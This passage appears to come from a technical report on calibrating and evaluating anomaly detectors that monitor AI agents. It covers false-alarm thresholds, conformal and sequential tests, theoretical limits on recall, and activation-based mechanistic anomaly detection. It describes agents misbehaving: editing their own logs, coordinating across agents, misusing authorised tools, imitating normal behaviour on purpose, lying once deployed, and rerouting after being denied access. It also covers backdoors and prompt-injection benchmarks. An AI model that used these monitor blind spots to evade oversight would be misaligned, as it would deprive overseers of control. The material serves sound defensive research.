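The arithmetic also depends on what counts as one item. If the million sessions come from 20,000 customers, and the company scores each customer's whole day, there are at most 10 harmful items in 20,000. A false alarm rate of 0.04% then gives a precision of about 50% at the same recall. But the detector has to flag a day in which only one of the fifty sessions is bad.

Scoring smaller items has the opposite effect. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) audits monitors that read the activations of language-model agents. Gao points out that staff deal with false alarms per task, while researchers often report them per step. If each of n steps has an independent chance p of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in the whole task is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A rate of 5% per step becomes 40% over ten steps and 64% over twenty.

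### Conformal p-values

So far the false alarm rate has been a given. In practice the operator has a raw score, such as a distance of 12, and needs to know how often normal sessions score that high. Conformal p-values answer this for any detector. The operator trains the detector on one part of the normal record, holds back n other normal sessions, and scores those as well. For each new session,

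p = (1 + number of reference scores at least as high) / (n + 1).

If four of 999 held-back sessions score at least as high as the new one, p is 5/1,000, or 0.005. The operator flags every session with p at or below some level α, so a normal session has at most an α chance of being flagged.

This guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the held-back sessions and the new one is equally likely. Independent draws from the same distribution meet this condition. If it holds, a new normal session is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so its chance of landing in the top five is 5 in 1,000. This is true even if the scores don't follow a bell curve or measure novelty well. However, the operator must keep the held-back sessions out of the detector's training, as *ConfHit* (2026) states, because a detector usually gives lower scores to sessions it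 has trained on.

Steps within one session are not exchangeable, because an agent's fortieth action depends on its thirty-ninth. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) deals with this for two-armed robots by reducing each trajectory to one number, the highest value of its smoothed score. Then only the trajectories have to be exchangeable. This also stops false alarms from compounding across steps, since the threshold now limits false alarms per trajectory.

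Researchers have begun to apply the method to language-model agents. To find the steps that contributed to a failure, *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) trains a model only on successful trajectories and measures how badly it predicts each step of the failed one. It sets the threshold from the model's errors on held-out successful trajectories. *GridAnchor* (2026) uses conformal p-values to test the claims that specialised agents send each other while they run an electricity grid.

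### How many reference sessions a threshold needs

A session more extreme than all n held-back sessions in the reference set gets a p-value of 1/(n + 1), the lowest possible. The company therefore needs about 125,000 held-back sessions to use a false alarm rate of 0.0008%, or 1 in 125,000, because with fewer, no session could set off the alarm.

Even 125,000 sessions is a bare minimum, because the guarantee is an average over all the reference sets the company could have collected. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) stress in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that this gives little assurance to someone who has only one set. With 100 reference points and a nominal rate of 10%, the true rate has a real chance of being above 15%. With 125,000 sessions and a threshold at the highest score among them, the true rate is more than double the intended one about one time in seven.

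A company that wants more certainty can use a formula that Gao applies to agent monitors. To be confident at level 1 − δ that the false alarm rate is at most α, it needs

n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α).

For 95% confidence, this gives 59 independent normal cases for a rate of 5% and about 374,000 for a rate of 0.0008%. One of Gao's four tests, on agents that operate business software through a browser, had only 23 such cases, too few to certify any threshold even for a rate of 10%. The test rules therefore required the monitor to abstain. Gao notes that reporting its zero false alarms as a success would have been misleading.

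The company may care more about the share of alarms that are false than about the false alarm rate. The expected value of this share is the false discovery rate, and the usual way to control it is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure of 1995. The company sorts the day's m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k such that the k-th p-value is at most k·φ/m, where φ is the false discovery rate it will tolerate. It then flags the first k sessions. To flag eight sessions out of a million at φ = 10%, the eighth-smallest p-value must be at most 8 × 0.1/1,000,000, or 1 in 1,250,000. P-values that small require about 1.25 million reference sessions.

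All the p-values in this procedure depend on the same reference set, and such dependence can invalidate a statistical test. Bates and colleagues prove that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure remains valid despite it. Fisher's method, which combines many p-values to test whether any case was abnormal, is no longer valid. With three times as many new cases as reference cases, a Fisher test with a nominal error rate of 5% raises a false alarm 20.5% of the time.

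*Conformal Selection under Prevalence Shift* (2026) proves in general that a small reference set can stop even a perfect detector from raising an alarm. If all ten harmful sessions score higher than every normal one, and the company has 100,000 reference sessions, the harmful sessions each get a p-value of about 1 in 100,000. Roughly ten normal sessions get the same p-value because they happen to score higher than every reference session. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure flags sessions at that p-value only if there are at least 100 of them. There are about twenty, so on almost every day the company gets no alarm.

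Some statistical methods need less data. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) describes methods that reuse the training sessions for calibration, and a smoothed version whose p-values have no lower limit. But smoothing extends the distribution of normal scores beyond the highest one in the data, so an operator who relies on it for one-in-a-million events is trusting the shape of a curve where there are no observations.

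Nobody can read 1.25 million trajectories to check that none are harmful. At the company's base rate, an unreviewed record of that size would contain about 12 harmful sessions. If the detector works well, those 12 have the highest scores in the record and push the threshold above the scores of most sessions the company wants to catch. The better the detector separates harmful sessions from normal ones, the more harmful sessions this contamination causes it to miss.

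### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee limits false alarms but sets no minimum for recall. A detector that ignored each session's content and gave it a random score would meet the guarantee, but at a false alarm rate of 0.0008% it would catch only 0.0008% of harmful sessions.

A monitor can have a high AUROC and still miss every case at the threshold chosen for it. In Gao's test on AgentDojo, a monitor had to predict whether an agent would carry out an instruction that an attacker had hidden in a tool's output. One version reached an AUROC of 0.92, but at a threshold calibrated for 5% false alarms, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed.

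Such a result is possible because AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that no operator would use. If six of 100 normal sessions score higher than every harmful session, and the other 94 score lower than every harmful session, AUROC is 0.94 but recall at a 5% false alarm rate is zero. Gao also tried training a monitor specifically for low false alarm rates, on a different task. AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, while recall at a 10% false alarm rate rose from 78% to 81%. That trial was exploratory, and a similar attempt at 5% made recall worse.

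*PrefixGuard* (2026), a warning system for agents, had a different problem. With thresholds calibrated for 10% false alarms, 25 of its 48 runs raised no alert on any test trajectory. The system assigned trajectories to a small number of risk states, and enough successful trajectories reached the riskiest state that alerting on it would have exceeded the false alarm limit. On one benchmark the system worked well, with 84% recall at a 9% false alarm rate.

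These monitors were trained on labelled examples of a known problem. A novelty detector has no such examples, so there is little reason to expect it to have better recall at the same false alarm rate. Gao's AgentDojo result covers only one small model and one kind of attack, with slightly fewer positive cases than the plan required.

The assumption of exchangeability is the other weak point. In the AgentDojo test, thresholds meant to give 10% false alarms gave between 18.7% and 20% on new cases, more than chance would explain. More reference data does not fix this. *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) shows this in particle physics, using calibration data from a slightly different region than the test data. The false alarm rate stayed near 8.7%, instead of the nominal 5%, even as the calibration set grew a thousandfold.

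In the physics example, giving more weight to the reference cases that most resemble current conditions brought the rate back to 5%, but required about twice as much data. Weighting too heavily can also limit how small the p-value gets. According to *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation* (2026), the smallest possible p-value with weighting is the new case's share of the total weight. If that share is 1%, no score can bring p below 0.01.

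### Evidence that accumulates over time

An operator who monitors a stream of behaviour tests it repeatedly, and each test is another chance of a false alarm. A daily test with a false alarm rate of 1% has a 97% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. *Who Drifted* (2026), which studies whether a change in evaluation results comes from the AI system or from the model that judges it, measured this effect by repeating a standard test at the 5% level after every observation. On streams where nothing had changed, the test raised a false alarm 75% of the time on one dataset and 67% on the other.

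Sequential tests avoid this by keeping a running total of evidence. The total starts at 1, and each new observation multiplies it by q(x)/p(x), where q now describes the suspected change. Under normal behaviour the average multiplier is exactly 1, so the total has no tendency to grow. Ville's inequality guarantees that the chance of the total ever reaching 1/α is at most α. An operator who waits for a total of 100 before raising an alarm has at most a 1% chance of a false alarm, however long the monitoring lasts.

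Suppose an agent contacts an unfamiliar host in 1% of normal sessions, and the operator is worried about an increase to 5%. Each session with an unfamiliar host multiplies the total by 5, and each session without one multiplies it by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96. If the first three sessions all include an unfamiliar host, the total reaches 125, which is above the threshold of 100 and triggers the alarm. If the rate does rise to 5%, the total takes about 110 sessions on average to reach 100.

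The operator had to specify the 5%, so the method still requires a guess at the unknown numerator. If an agent leaks data through hosts it already uses, the total keeps falling. The guarantee about false alarms holds whichever alternative the operator picks, but the speed of detection depends on that choice. A long normal period also delays detection of a later change. After 100 sessions without an unfamiliar host, the total is down to about 0.016, and it has to recover from there before it can trigger an alarm. A common remedy, which goes back to E. S. Page in 1954, is to reset the total to its starting value whenever it drops below that value. The operator then loses the bound on the probability of ever raising a false alarm and gets a long average time between false alarms instead.

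*E-valuator* (2025) applies sequential testing to agents. A separate verifier model scores the trajectory after each step, and the method accumulates evidence that the scores resemble those of failed runs more than those of successful ones. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) notes that a second version of the method uses a lower threshold. This version detects more failures, but its guarantee holds only with high probability over the calibration sample. Both versions need examples of failed runs, so they are practical for known kinds of failure.

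On the *Who Drifted* streams, the sequential test raised false alarms in 3% of cases without a change, and on one of the datasets it detected each of three changes in 97% of cases. This is good evidence that the test can detect persistent changes in a measured quantity. Accumulating evidence helps little with a single harmful session in a large stream, because there may be no second observation to add.

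### A fixed or a refreshed reference set

Every method so far compares new behaviour with a reference set from an earlier period. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) describes one such method, for catching a compromised server that leaks a model's weights. The operator must collect the calibration responses while the server is known to be trustworthy, and the guarantee covers only deviations that begin later. The prompts, model, hardware and serving software must also stay the same, a condition that few commercial products meet for long.

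The operator can respond to changes by refreshing the reference set, but the alarm can then miss gradual change. Suppose an agent's average behaviour moves by 0.5 standard deviations a week in the same direction, and the alarm goes off when the weekly average is more than 3 standard deviations from the reference. If the operator refreshes the reference every week, the alarm never goes off, because each weekly average is only 0.5 standard deviations from the one before.

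| Week | Distance from a fixed reference | Distance from last week's reference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 3.5, alarm | 0.5 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 0.5 |

If the reference is refreshed weekly, the alarm never goes off, although the agent moves 10 deviations in 20 weeks. With a fixed reference, the alarm goes off in week 7. But if the company gives the agent a new tool in week 2 that shifts its average by 5 deviations, the fixed reference triggers an alarm that week and every week after. Helm and colleagues avoided most alarms about ordinary learning by recalculating the band, but this would also have prevented alarms about a slow change for the worse.

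Attackers can exploit this by training a detector to classify their activity as normal, which Axelsson lists among the known weaknesses of anomaly detection. An agent can have the same effect unintentionally if its behaviour changes a little with each update.

A delayed reference is a compromise in which the company always compares this week with the week 12 weeks earlier. A steady movement of 0.5 deviations a week still triggers the alarm in week 7, and any steady movement above 0.25 deviations a week eventually triggers it. After a legitimate change, the alarms stop within 12 weeks. Slower movements still go undetected, so it would make sense to keep one old reference set permanently and compare with it a few times a year.

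The company could also refresh the reference set only after someone has approved the change. For autonomous systems in general, Hodge and colleagues describe deployment as including an update strategy that specifies the immediate response to an alert, an assessment of its impact and the steps to correct the problem. For a reference set, this would mean that a person explains the shift before the new behaviour becomes the standard. This takes more work than an automatic refresh, and the person may approve a bad change, but it leaves a record of the decision.

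### Choosing a threshold in practice

Many operators will start from the number of alarms their staff can read. If a reviewer needs ten minutes per session, one person can read about 50 a day, so the company sends them the 50 sessions with the highest scores. If 10 of the day's sessions are harmful and the detector puts 8 of them in the top 50, precision is 16%. This rule needs no reference set of a million sessions and produces a predictable workload. But its threshold moves with the traffic, so the reviewer gets 50 alarms whether the day had no harmful sessions or 500. With a fixed threshold, the number of alarms would at least show the difference.

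The cost rule can justify hiring a second reviewer or having none at all. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes this dilemma in network security, where acting on every alarm is expensive when hackers are rare among users, but ignoring the alarms makes the system useless. The rule's weak point is that it needs the cost of a missed session, which is as much a guess as the base rate when nobody has foreseen the behaviour.

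Planted test cases let an operator estimate recall, which conformal methods do not. The operator inserts trajectories known to be harmful into the stream and lowers the threshold until the detector catches enough of them. The estimate is rough when few cases are planted: a detector that catches 16 of 20 could have a true recall from about 56% to 94%.

The larger problem is that somebody had to think of the cases. Axelsson discusses an evaluation in which a US laboratory planted attacks in a simulated network, with traffic modelled on an air force base's. Detection rates fell sharply on attacks new to the detectors. This is not surprising, because all of the detectors looked for known signatures. A novelty detector might have done better.

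False alarms did not increase in that evaluation, and Axelsson suspects this was because the harmless traffic had hardly changed. An operator who plants cases should therefore include harmless novelties too, such as sessions with a newly released tool.

Several detectors used in sequence can reach a false alarm rate that no single detector achieves. For example, a fast first detector might flag 1% of the company's harmless sessions and nine of the ten harmful ones. A slower model then reviews these roughly 10,000 sessions and flags only ten harmless ones and eight harmful ones. Staff receive 18 alarms a day, with a precision of 44%.

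This calculation assumes that the reviewing model can clear 99.9% of the sessions the first detector flags. It may be able to if it uses different information, such as the full trajectory and the customer's permissions instead of the same two counts. If both tiers use the same embedding, the second will also flag most of the first tier's false alarms. A harmful session that the first tier doesn't flag never reaches the second, so overall recall can't exceed that of the first detector, which is the cheapest to run.

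## Theory: why a dangerous behaviour can look ordinary

Thresholds, calibration and second reviewers all depend on the order in which a detector ranks sessions. If a harmful session ranks among the normal ones, the operator can catch it only by flagging a large share of the normal ones too. This happens more often when harmful behaviour tends not to be unusual, or when the detector receives less of the information that makes it unusual.

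### Novelty and harm

Novelty depends on how a session compares with a reference set. Harm depends on what the session does to people, money or systems. The sessions from the customer-service example cover all four combinations:

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Novel | The agent spreads a customer's file across thirty hosts (score 28) | The agent does a large bulk job (score 32) |
| Familiar | The agent sends a file to the wrong person (score 0) | The agent handles a routine request (score 0 or 1) |

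The detector's formula measures distances, not consequences, so it ranks sessions by novelty alone. It detects harmful sessions only to the extent that they are also unusual in a given deployment. An operator can check whether past incidents were unusual but has to assume that future ones will be.

Hodge and colleagues separate novelty from approval in a similar way. Developers of a self-driving car define in advance the conditions in which it may operate. A rare road sign that appears in only a few training images falls within those conditions, yet the car's vision model may never have learned it. An alarm that flagged the sign as novel would be correct, even though the car was still operating within the conditions its developers had defined.

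### A ceiling on recall

A detector with a fixed threshold divides all possible behaviours into those it flags and those it passes. Let A be the set it flags. With p for normal behaviour and q for harmful behaviour, as before, the false alarm rate is p(A) and recall is q(A). The total variation distance between p and q is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set:

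TV(p, q) = max |q(S) − p(S)| over all sets S.

It is 0 if harmful and normal behaviour have the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. Since A is one of the sets S, q(A) − p(A) cannot be larger than this distance, and therefore

recall ≤ false alarm rate + TV(p, q).

With a total variation (TV) distance of 0.10 and a false alarm rate of 0.1%, recall cannot exceed 10.1%, so at least about 90 of every 100 harmful sessions get through, however good the score is. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) applies the same bound to distinguishing machine-written text from human text. The bound also limits AUROC to 1/2 + TV − TV²/2, which is 0.595 for a distance of 0.10.

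Detectors can fall far short of the ceiling. Suppose harmful sessions contact an outside host 20% of the time and normal sessions 10% of the time, and they are otherwise identical. The distance is 0.10. To keep the false alarm rate at 0.1%, the detector can flag only 1% of the sessions that contact an outside host, so it catches 0.2% of the harmful ones.

Now suppose that 10% of harmful sessions delete a backup, which normal sessions never do, and the other 90% look normal. The distance is again 0.10, but the detector can flag every deletion and so catch about 10.1% of harmful sessions. AUROC is 0.55 in both cases, so it does not show this fiftyfold difference in recall.

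The distance in the formula is between behaviours as the detector receives them. If the detector records only tool calls and hosts, and these have the same distribution in sessions with misdirected files as in normal sessions, the distance is 0 and recall can't exceed the false alarm rate. Also recording the recipient may raise the distance close to 1. Leaving out detail can only lower the distance or leave it unchanged. The bound therefore also applies to known-category monitors that receive the same representation.

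An operator cannot calculate the distance without examples of the harmful behaviour. The bound is mainly useful for deciding where to put effort, because it shows when only a better record, not a better score, can improve detection.

### No score works against every alternative

The ceiling concerns one kind of harmful behaviour at a time, but an operator who wants to catch anything unforeseen would need a detector that works against every kind. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) prove in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that no test of single items can do this. For any score, some behaviours differ from normal behaviour but produce exactly the same distribution of scores. Recall on these behaviours equals the false alarm rate at every threshold, so the detector does no better than flagging sessions at random.

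The proof requires that the score does not completely determine the behaviour. This holds when a score discards information. If an embedding of 3,072 numbers is reduced to one, many different embeddings will share the same score. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a two-dimensional bell curve. They move every point onto a diagonal line while keeping its distance from the centre. The line looks clearly different from the original round cloud, but each point keeps the same density under the bell curve. A density score therefore can't separate the two, and neither can the typicality score of Nalisnick and colleagues when it tests one item at a time.

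Something similar could happen with an agent that opens one customer's record per session, choosing among 100 customers equally often. Suppose it starts opening the same customer's record every time. Each session still has a probability of 1/100 under the old pattern, so its novelty score, −log p, is 4.6 before and after the change.

The theorem shows that every score has blind spots, but the behaviour in a blind spot may be harmless or may never occur, so detectors may still do better than chance in general. Zhang and colleagues conclude that researchers need to specify which alternatives matter before they compare detectors.

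Zhang and colleagues also disagree with the typicality explanation for image models that assign high density to house numbers. It holds that house numbers really do lie in a high-density region of the distribution of animal and vehicle photographs. They argue that nobody would expect to draw a house number from that distribution even in infinitely many attempts, so the correct density would be zero and the model is wrong.

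A small error in a model's probabilities is enough to make foreign items score as more normal than normal ones. Suppose there are 1,000,000 equally likely normal items and 10,000 foreign items that never occur. If the model moves 1% of its probability to the foreign items, each of them gets a probability of 1 in a million, while each normal item gets 0.99 in a million. Every foreign item then scores higher than every normal one, even though 99% of what the model generates is normal.

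*The Signal in the Noise* (2026) still reports both explanations, along with a third, that superficial features common to many datasets dominate the densities. The cause matters because a better model can correct an estimation error but can't separate behaviours that truly overlap. When they overlap, a more accurate model can even be worse at detection. Zhang and colleagues took one trained image model as the true distribution and trained a second, less accurate model on its output. The second model was slightly better at detecting photographs of celebrities, with an AUROC of 0.98 compared with 0.96 for the first.

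### When detection can be learned

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) study what an algorithm can achieve if it trains only on normal data. They call detection learnable for a set of situations if a single algorithm, given enough normal data, can get arbitrarily close to the best available rule in every one of them. By this standard, detection is not learnable across all possible situations unless the family of rules the algorithm chooses from is trivial.

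Much of the difficulty comes from overlap between normal and harmful behaviour. Suppose a pattern appears in 1% of normal sessions and 50% of harmful ones. If one session in ten is harmful, a company that wants the fewest errors should flag the pattern, because flagging it causes false alarms on 0.9% of all sessions, while ignoring it misses harm in 5%. If one session in a million is harmful, the company should not flag it. The normal data are identical in both situations, so an algorithm cannot learn which rule to use from normal data alone, however much it has. For novelty detection with standard neural networks, Fang and colleagues prove that a single situation with overlap makes the whole set of situations unlearnable.

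Detection can be unlearnable even when normal and novel behaviour do not overlap, because novel behaviour may lie anywhere that normal behaviour does not. With the same networks, detection across all non-overlapping cases is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. The number of possible agent logs of limited length is finite, but so large that the result provides little practical reassurance.

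Fang and colleagues also show that if there are finitely many possible normal distributions on a bounded space, detection is learnable exactly when a condition called compatibility holds. For each normal distribution, one rule must be nearly the best available both on normal behaviour and on every kind of novel behaviour that might accompany it. If one kind of harm consists entirely of routine actions, a rule that catches it has to flag routine sessions, so compatibility fails.

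Detection is also learnable under suitable conditions when novel behaviour always stays at least a fixed distance from normal behaviour, and a nearest-neighbour detector is then enough. Fang and colleagues leave open how far detection is possible when novel and normal cases are similar. Fang and Li (2024) extended the theory to the measures researchers commonly use to evaluate detectors, and again found that detection is learnable in some cases and impossible in others.

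### Whether detectors answer the right question

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) make a more practical criticism in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They study image classifiers, whose users want to know whether an image comes from a different distribution than the training data. Some detectors instead measure whether the classifier's internal features for the image are far from those of the training images, and others measure whether the classifier is uncertain which label to assign. An image can come from a different distribution without meeting either condition.

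For example, Li and colleagues trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Its training didn't require it to distinguish dogs from cats, so their features overlapped, and a distance-based detector reached an AUROC of only 0.537. Uncertainty was also unreliable, because classifiers were unsure about images like those in training when they contained several objects, and often confident about unfamiliar images. At thresholds that accepted 95% of normal images, common uncertainty scores also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average.

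A detector with a wrong model of normal data can outperform one with the correct model. Suppose normal items follow a bell curve centred at 0 and foreign items follow one centred at 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A detector that uses the correct normal density has an AUROC of about 0.86, because it also flags normal items far to the left. A detector that wrongly places the centre of normal data far to the left reaches 0.92, because it gives higher scores to items further right, where most foreign items are.

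These experiments tested classifiers, so their numbers do not carry over to agents. The argument still applies to a text embedding, because its developers probably trained it to group texts by meaning and had no reason to make it separate authorised from unauthorised access. Even if a detector correctly identified a different distribution, the operator would still not know whether the behaviour was harmful.

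### How harm passes as routine

Harmful behaviour can look ordinary even when nothing is hiding it, for example when ordinary steps are harmful in combination. Suppose an agent reads the salary file in one session in ten and emails outsiders in one session in five, but has never done both in the same session. If it then does both, a detector that scores actions separately will give each a low novelty score. Scoring pairs of actions would reveal the combination, but 200 kinds of action form 19,900 pairs and about 1.3 million triples. Many harmless combinations will also be missing from the reference set, so they would look novel too.

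An agent may also use an authorised tool for a purpose that nobody intended. If a customer-service agent starts issuing refunds so that angry customers will withdraw their complaints, the log shows the usual tool and amounts. The purpose may be visible in the agent's reasoning or in the conversation, but a detector that counts tool calls uses neither.

Averaging can hide a single odd step in a long session. Suppose steps in normal sessions have an average score of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. In a session of 100 steps, one step scores 12 and the others average 1, so the session's average is 1.11. The averages of normal sessions of that length have a standard deviation of about 0.1, so roughly one in seven is higher than 1.11. Scoring each session by its highest step, as in the test on two-armed robots, would give this session a score of 12.

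Some harm is visible only across many agents. If 500 agents each look up 20 different customer records, each agent's activity may look normal, but together they have copied a database of 10,000 customers. A detector that scores each agent separately never scores the combined lookups.

Harmful conduct may also be in the reference set already, either from the start or because a regularly refreshed set has absorbed it gradually.

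In October 2026, Chetan Arora, a cybersecurity academic at Monash University, gave The Indian Express his own list of what current monitoring is likely to miss:

- slow, persistent attempts that never look dramatic enough to raise an alarm
- coordination between agents that shows only at the level of the group
- agents that edit their own activity logs
- agents that use an authorised tool for an unintended purpose

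Arora also described agents that gain access to more and more tools while nobody reassesses whether their original task requires it. As an example of coordination, he cited the intrusion at Hugging Face, where "individually, none looked suspicious". He gave no figures on how often monitors miss each kind, so this is an expert's judgement rather than a measurement. His account agrees with the theory on group behaviour and authorised tools. Edited logs are a different problem, because the detector scores an altered record of the session.

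A capable model might also imitate normal behaviour on purpose, which would leave a novelty detector with little to measure.

### Are the most dangerous behaviours the least visible?

In some deployments, the most dangerous behaviours are the ones a novelty detector is least likely to flag. If the worst thing an agent can do consists of familiar actions, such as sending a file to the wrong person, the detector will rank it low however much damage it does.

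Selection during testing can also make dangerous behaviour look ordinary. Suppose a model has 100 severe faults, half of them conspicuous, and testers find and fix 90% of the conspicuous ones and 10% of the others. Five conspicuous and 45 inconspicuous faults remain, so only 10% of the severe faults left at release are easy to see.

This alone does not make severe faults harder to see than mild ones, because mild faults go through the same tests. A difference appears if testers search harder for severe faults. If they fix only 50% of the conspicuous mild faults and again 10% of the others, 25 conspicuous and 45 inconspicuous mild faults remain, so 36% of the remaining mild faults are conspicuous. The severe faults that reach users are then harder to see, on average, than the mild ones, although there was no such difference before testing.

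The strong claim does not follow in general. A new capability often needs new actions. An agent that breaks into a server for the first time will probably run commands and contact hosts that do not appear in its reference set. Greater harm also often takes more steps, and copying 10,000 records through one agent leaves a much larger trace than copying one record. In Fang and colleagues' terms, such behaviour may be far enough from normal for detection to be learnable. The impossibility theorems do not support the claim either, because they show that blind spots exist but include no measure of danger.

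Arora's example of a warning sign was fairly visible. An OpenAI agent asked to summarise public data on medical spending was denied access to the Australian Medicare website and then tried another route. Arora thought the monitoring system should have treated this sequence as a red flag. The agent left a distinctive trace, but somebody had to decide that it mattered.

Past incidents can't show how often dangerous behaviour looks ordinary, because the list of known incidents leaves out the ones nobody noticed. The defensible claim is that a low novelty score is poor evidence of safety when familiar actions could do serious harm.

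### What operators can do, and what it costs

More context, such as who receives a file or what task the agent was assigned, can increase the distance between harmful and normal behaviour, but a detector may not be able to use the added information. Suppose one feature shifts by 4 standard deviations in harmful sessions, which would be obvious if the detector used only that feature. If the detector also uses 100 irrelevant features and measures squared distance from the average, normal sessions score about 101, give or take 14. The shift adds 16, so a harmful session scores only about 1.1 standard deviations above the average normal session.

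In image models, Li and colleagues found that keeping only the dimensions that best separated foreign images from normal ones raised AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best dimensions for one dataset of foreign images made detection worse on others. An operator who doesn't know what the harm will look like therefore can't reliably choose the right dimensions.

Testing sessions in batches can reveal differences that no single session shows. For example, a batch would expose the agent that opens the same customer's record every time. Chakraborty and colleagues point out that, with independent samples, the total variation distance between batches approaches 1 as the batches grow, provided the two sources differ at all. They estimate that the number of samples needed is on the order of 1/TV², multiplied by a factor that depends on the accuracy required.

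That formula fits small changes in frequency better than completely new actions. The table gives the number of sessions needed for an AUROC of 0.99 in the earlier examples of outside hosts and deleted backups.

| Sessions in the batch from the harmful source | Outside hosts, 20% against 10% | Deleted backups, 10% against none |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | About 135 | 38 |
| 1% of them | About 980,000 | About 3,900 |

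Testing sessions in batches therefore works best when the operator can group them by a likely common cause, such as one customer, one model version or one group of cooperating agents. Like the typicality test, it delays detection, and it may miss an accident that occurs only once.

Monitoring a model's activations is another way to distinguish dangerous behaviour from ordinary behaviour, because activations may differ even when actions look the same. The operator needs access to the activations, which companies that rent a model usually lack. Even with access, if an agent sends a file to the wrong person because it has mistaken one customer for another, its activations may look just like those of an ordinary delivery.

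Using a more capable model does not guarantee that novel cases can be reliably told apart from normal ones either. Li and colleagues gave a simple classifier labelled examples of both normal and foreign images, an advantage no novelty detector has. Even with features from the largest vision model they tested, its AUROC on the hardest comparison was still more than 5 percentage points below perfect.

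The remaining option is to assume something about what harm looks like. Li and colleagues trained an image classifier with an extra category for foreign objects, using cups and skyscrapers as examples. It then classified bottles and cans as foreign, but not hamsters and mice, which were closer to porcupines, one of its normal categories. Another method, outlier exposure, trains a classifier to be unsure about a collection of foreign examples. It improved detection on most of their tests of new categories, but reduced accuracy on altered versions of familiar images by more than 10%.

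*The Signal in the Noise* describes Likelihood Regret, a method from Xiao and colleagues that doesn't need foreign examples. It briefly trains a generative model further on the item being tested and measures how much the item's likelihood improves. Extra training for every item would be expensive for a company with a million sessions a day. The method still produces a single score, so the theorem of Zhang and colleagues suggests that it too has blind spots.

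Operators can also make weaker assumptions, about what an agent is allowed to do rather than what form the harm will take. Arora told The Indian Express that a monitoring system "can only be as good as the boundary it checks against", and that many organisations do not write this boundary down. An operator could, for example, flag any agent that is denied access and then tries another route, without listing possible harms. But this rule would also flag an agent that is denied access to one public library catalogue and looks up the book in another.

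## Experiments with detectors that read a model's internal activity

A model's activations may differ from normal even when the log contains nothing unusual. Mechanistic anomaly detection uses this difference to flag outputs that the model seems to have produced for an unusual reason.

### The diamond in the vault

Paul Christiano set out the idea in 2022 in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of finding out what a model knows when nobody can rely on its output.

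His example is a diamond in a vault full of cameras. An AI model predicts what the cameras will show over the next hour, and the owner sees only the predicted images. These can show the same undisturbed diamond whether the real one is safe or a thief is about to tamper with the cameras or leave a fake.

The owner starts with a set of cases in which the diamond appears safe because it is safe, and explains from the model's weights why the model predicts an undisturbed diamond in these cases. The explanation might be that the cameras keep receiving light from the same stable object. For every new prediction, the owner checks whether this explanation still holds. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the image stays the same only because the thief copied the diamond's appearance, so the usual explanation fails.

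The owner does not need to anticipate fakes or camera tampering, because the alarm depends only on the usual reason being absent. In terms of the total-variation bound, the detector has a richer record, where two behaviours can be far apart even if their outputs are identical.

Let f(x) be a number that describes the model's output on input x, and let E[f] be its average over the trusted cases. The proposed detector should measure how much of the difference f(x) − E[f] comes from the normal reasons, which also makes it different from a search for strange inputs.

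All this assumes that the trusted cases are clean and that somebody can find the explanation. ARC conceded that it had no adequate definition of "explanation" and that there was a good chance nobody could find explanations for the relevant behaviour. The proposal also assumes that good and bad reasons differ inside the model. Christiano's hardest case is a model that answers honestly during training only because honesty helps it survive, then starts lying once it is deployed. Both behaviours use the same parts of the model. He hoped that a detector could still tell them apart, because the answers vary with the model's beliefs during training and with what is useful to say after deployment.

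ARC suggested backdoors as a first test. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour trained into a model and set off by a trigger, such as a code word. Researchers know which inputs contain the trigger, so they can check whether a detector flags the right ones. Without a definition of "explanation", though, they have had to measure something simpler, usually how far the activations are from trusted ones. This differs from measuring whether the reason for a model's behaviour is unusual, so the original idea could still be right even if these detectors fail.

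### Alice and Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight language models on each of twelve sets of two-choice questions, which gave them 96 "quirky" models. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to follow a fallible rule when it contained Bob. Under Bob's rule for addition, for example, a sum is correct if it equals the true sum with the first digit raised by one, so 52 + 31 = 93 counts as correct. His rule for deciding whether one sentence contradicts another depends only on whether words such as "not" and "never" appear.

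The detector trained on Alice's answers to the easiest quarter of the questions, with no examples from Bob. It then had to separate Bob's answers from Alice's on the hardest quarter. This imitates a situation in which people can check a model's easy answers but not its hard ones.

For each layer of the model, Mallen and colleagues trained a probe, a simple linear classifier that reads the activations and predicts the answer. They collected the outputs of all the probes into one list of numbers x per question, fitted a bell curve with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ to the trusted lists, and scored each new question by its Mahalanobis distance:

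√((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)).

This distance accounts for how the numbers normally vary together. Suppose two numbers each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.9. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are the same straight-line distance from the average, but their Mahalanobis distances are 2.1 and 8.9, because the two numbers rarely move in opposite directions.

The average AUROC was 0.95. EleutherAI, the non-profit research group behind the work, later reported that it was close to 0.99 on the datasets where the models had become strongly quirky.

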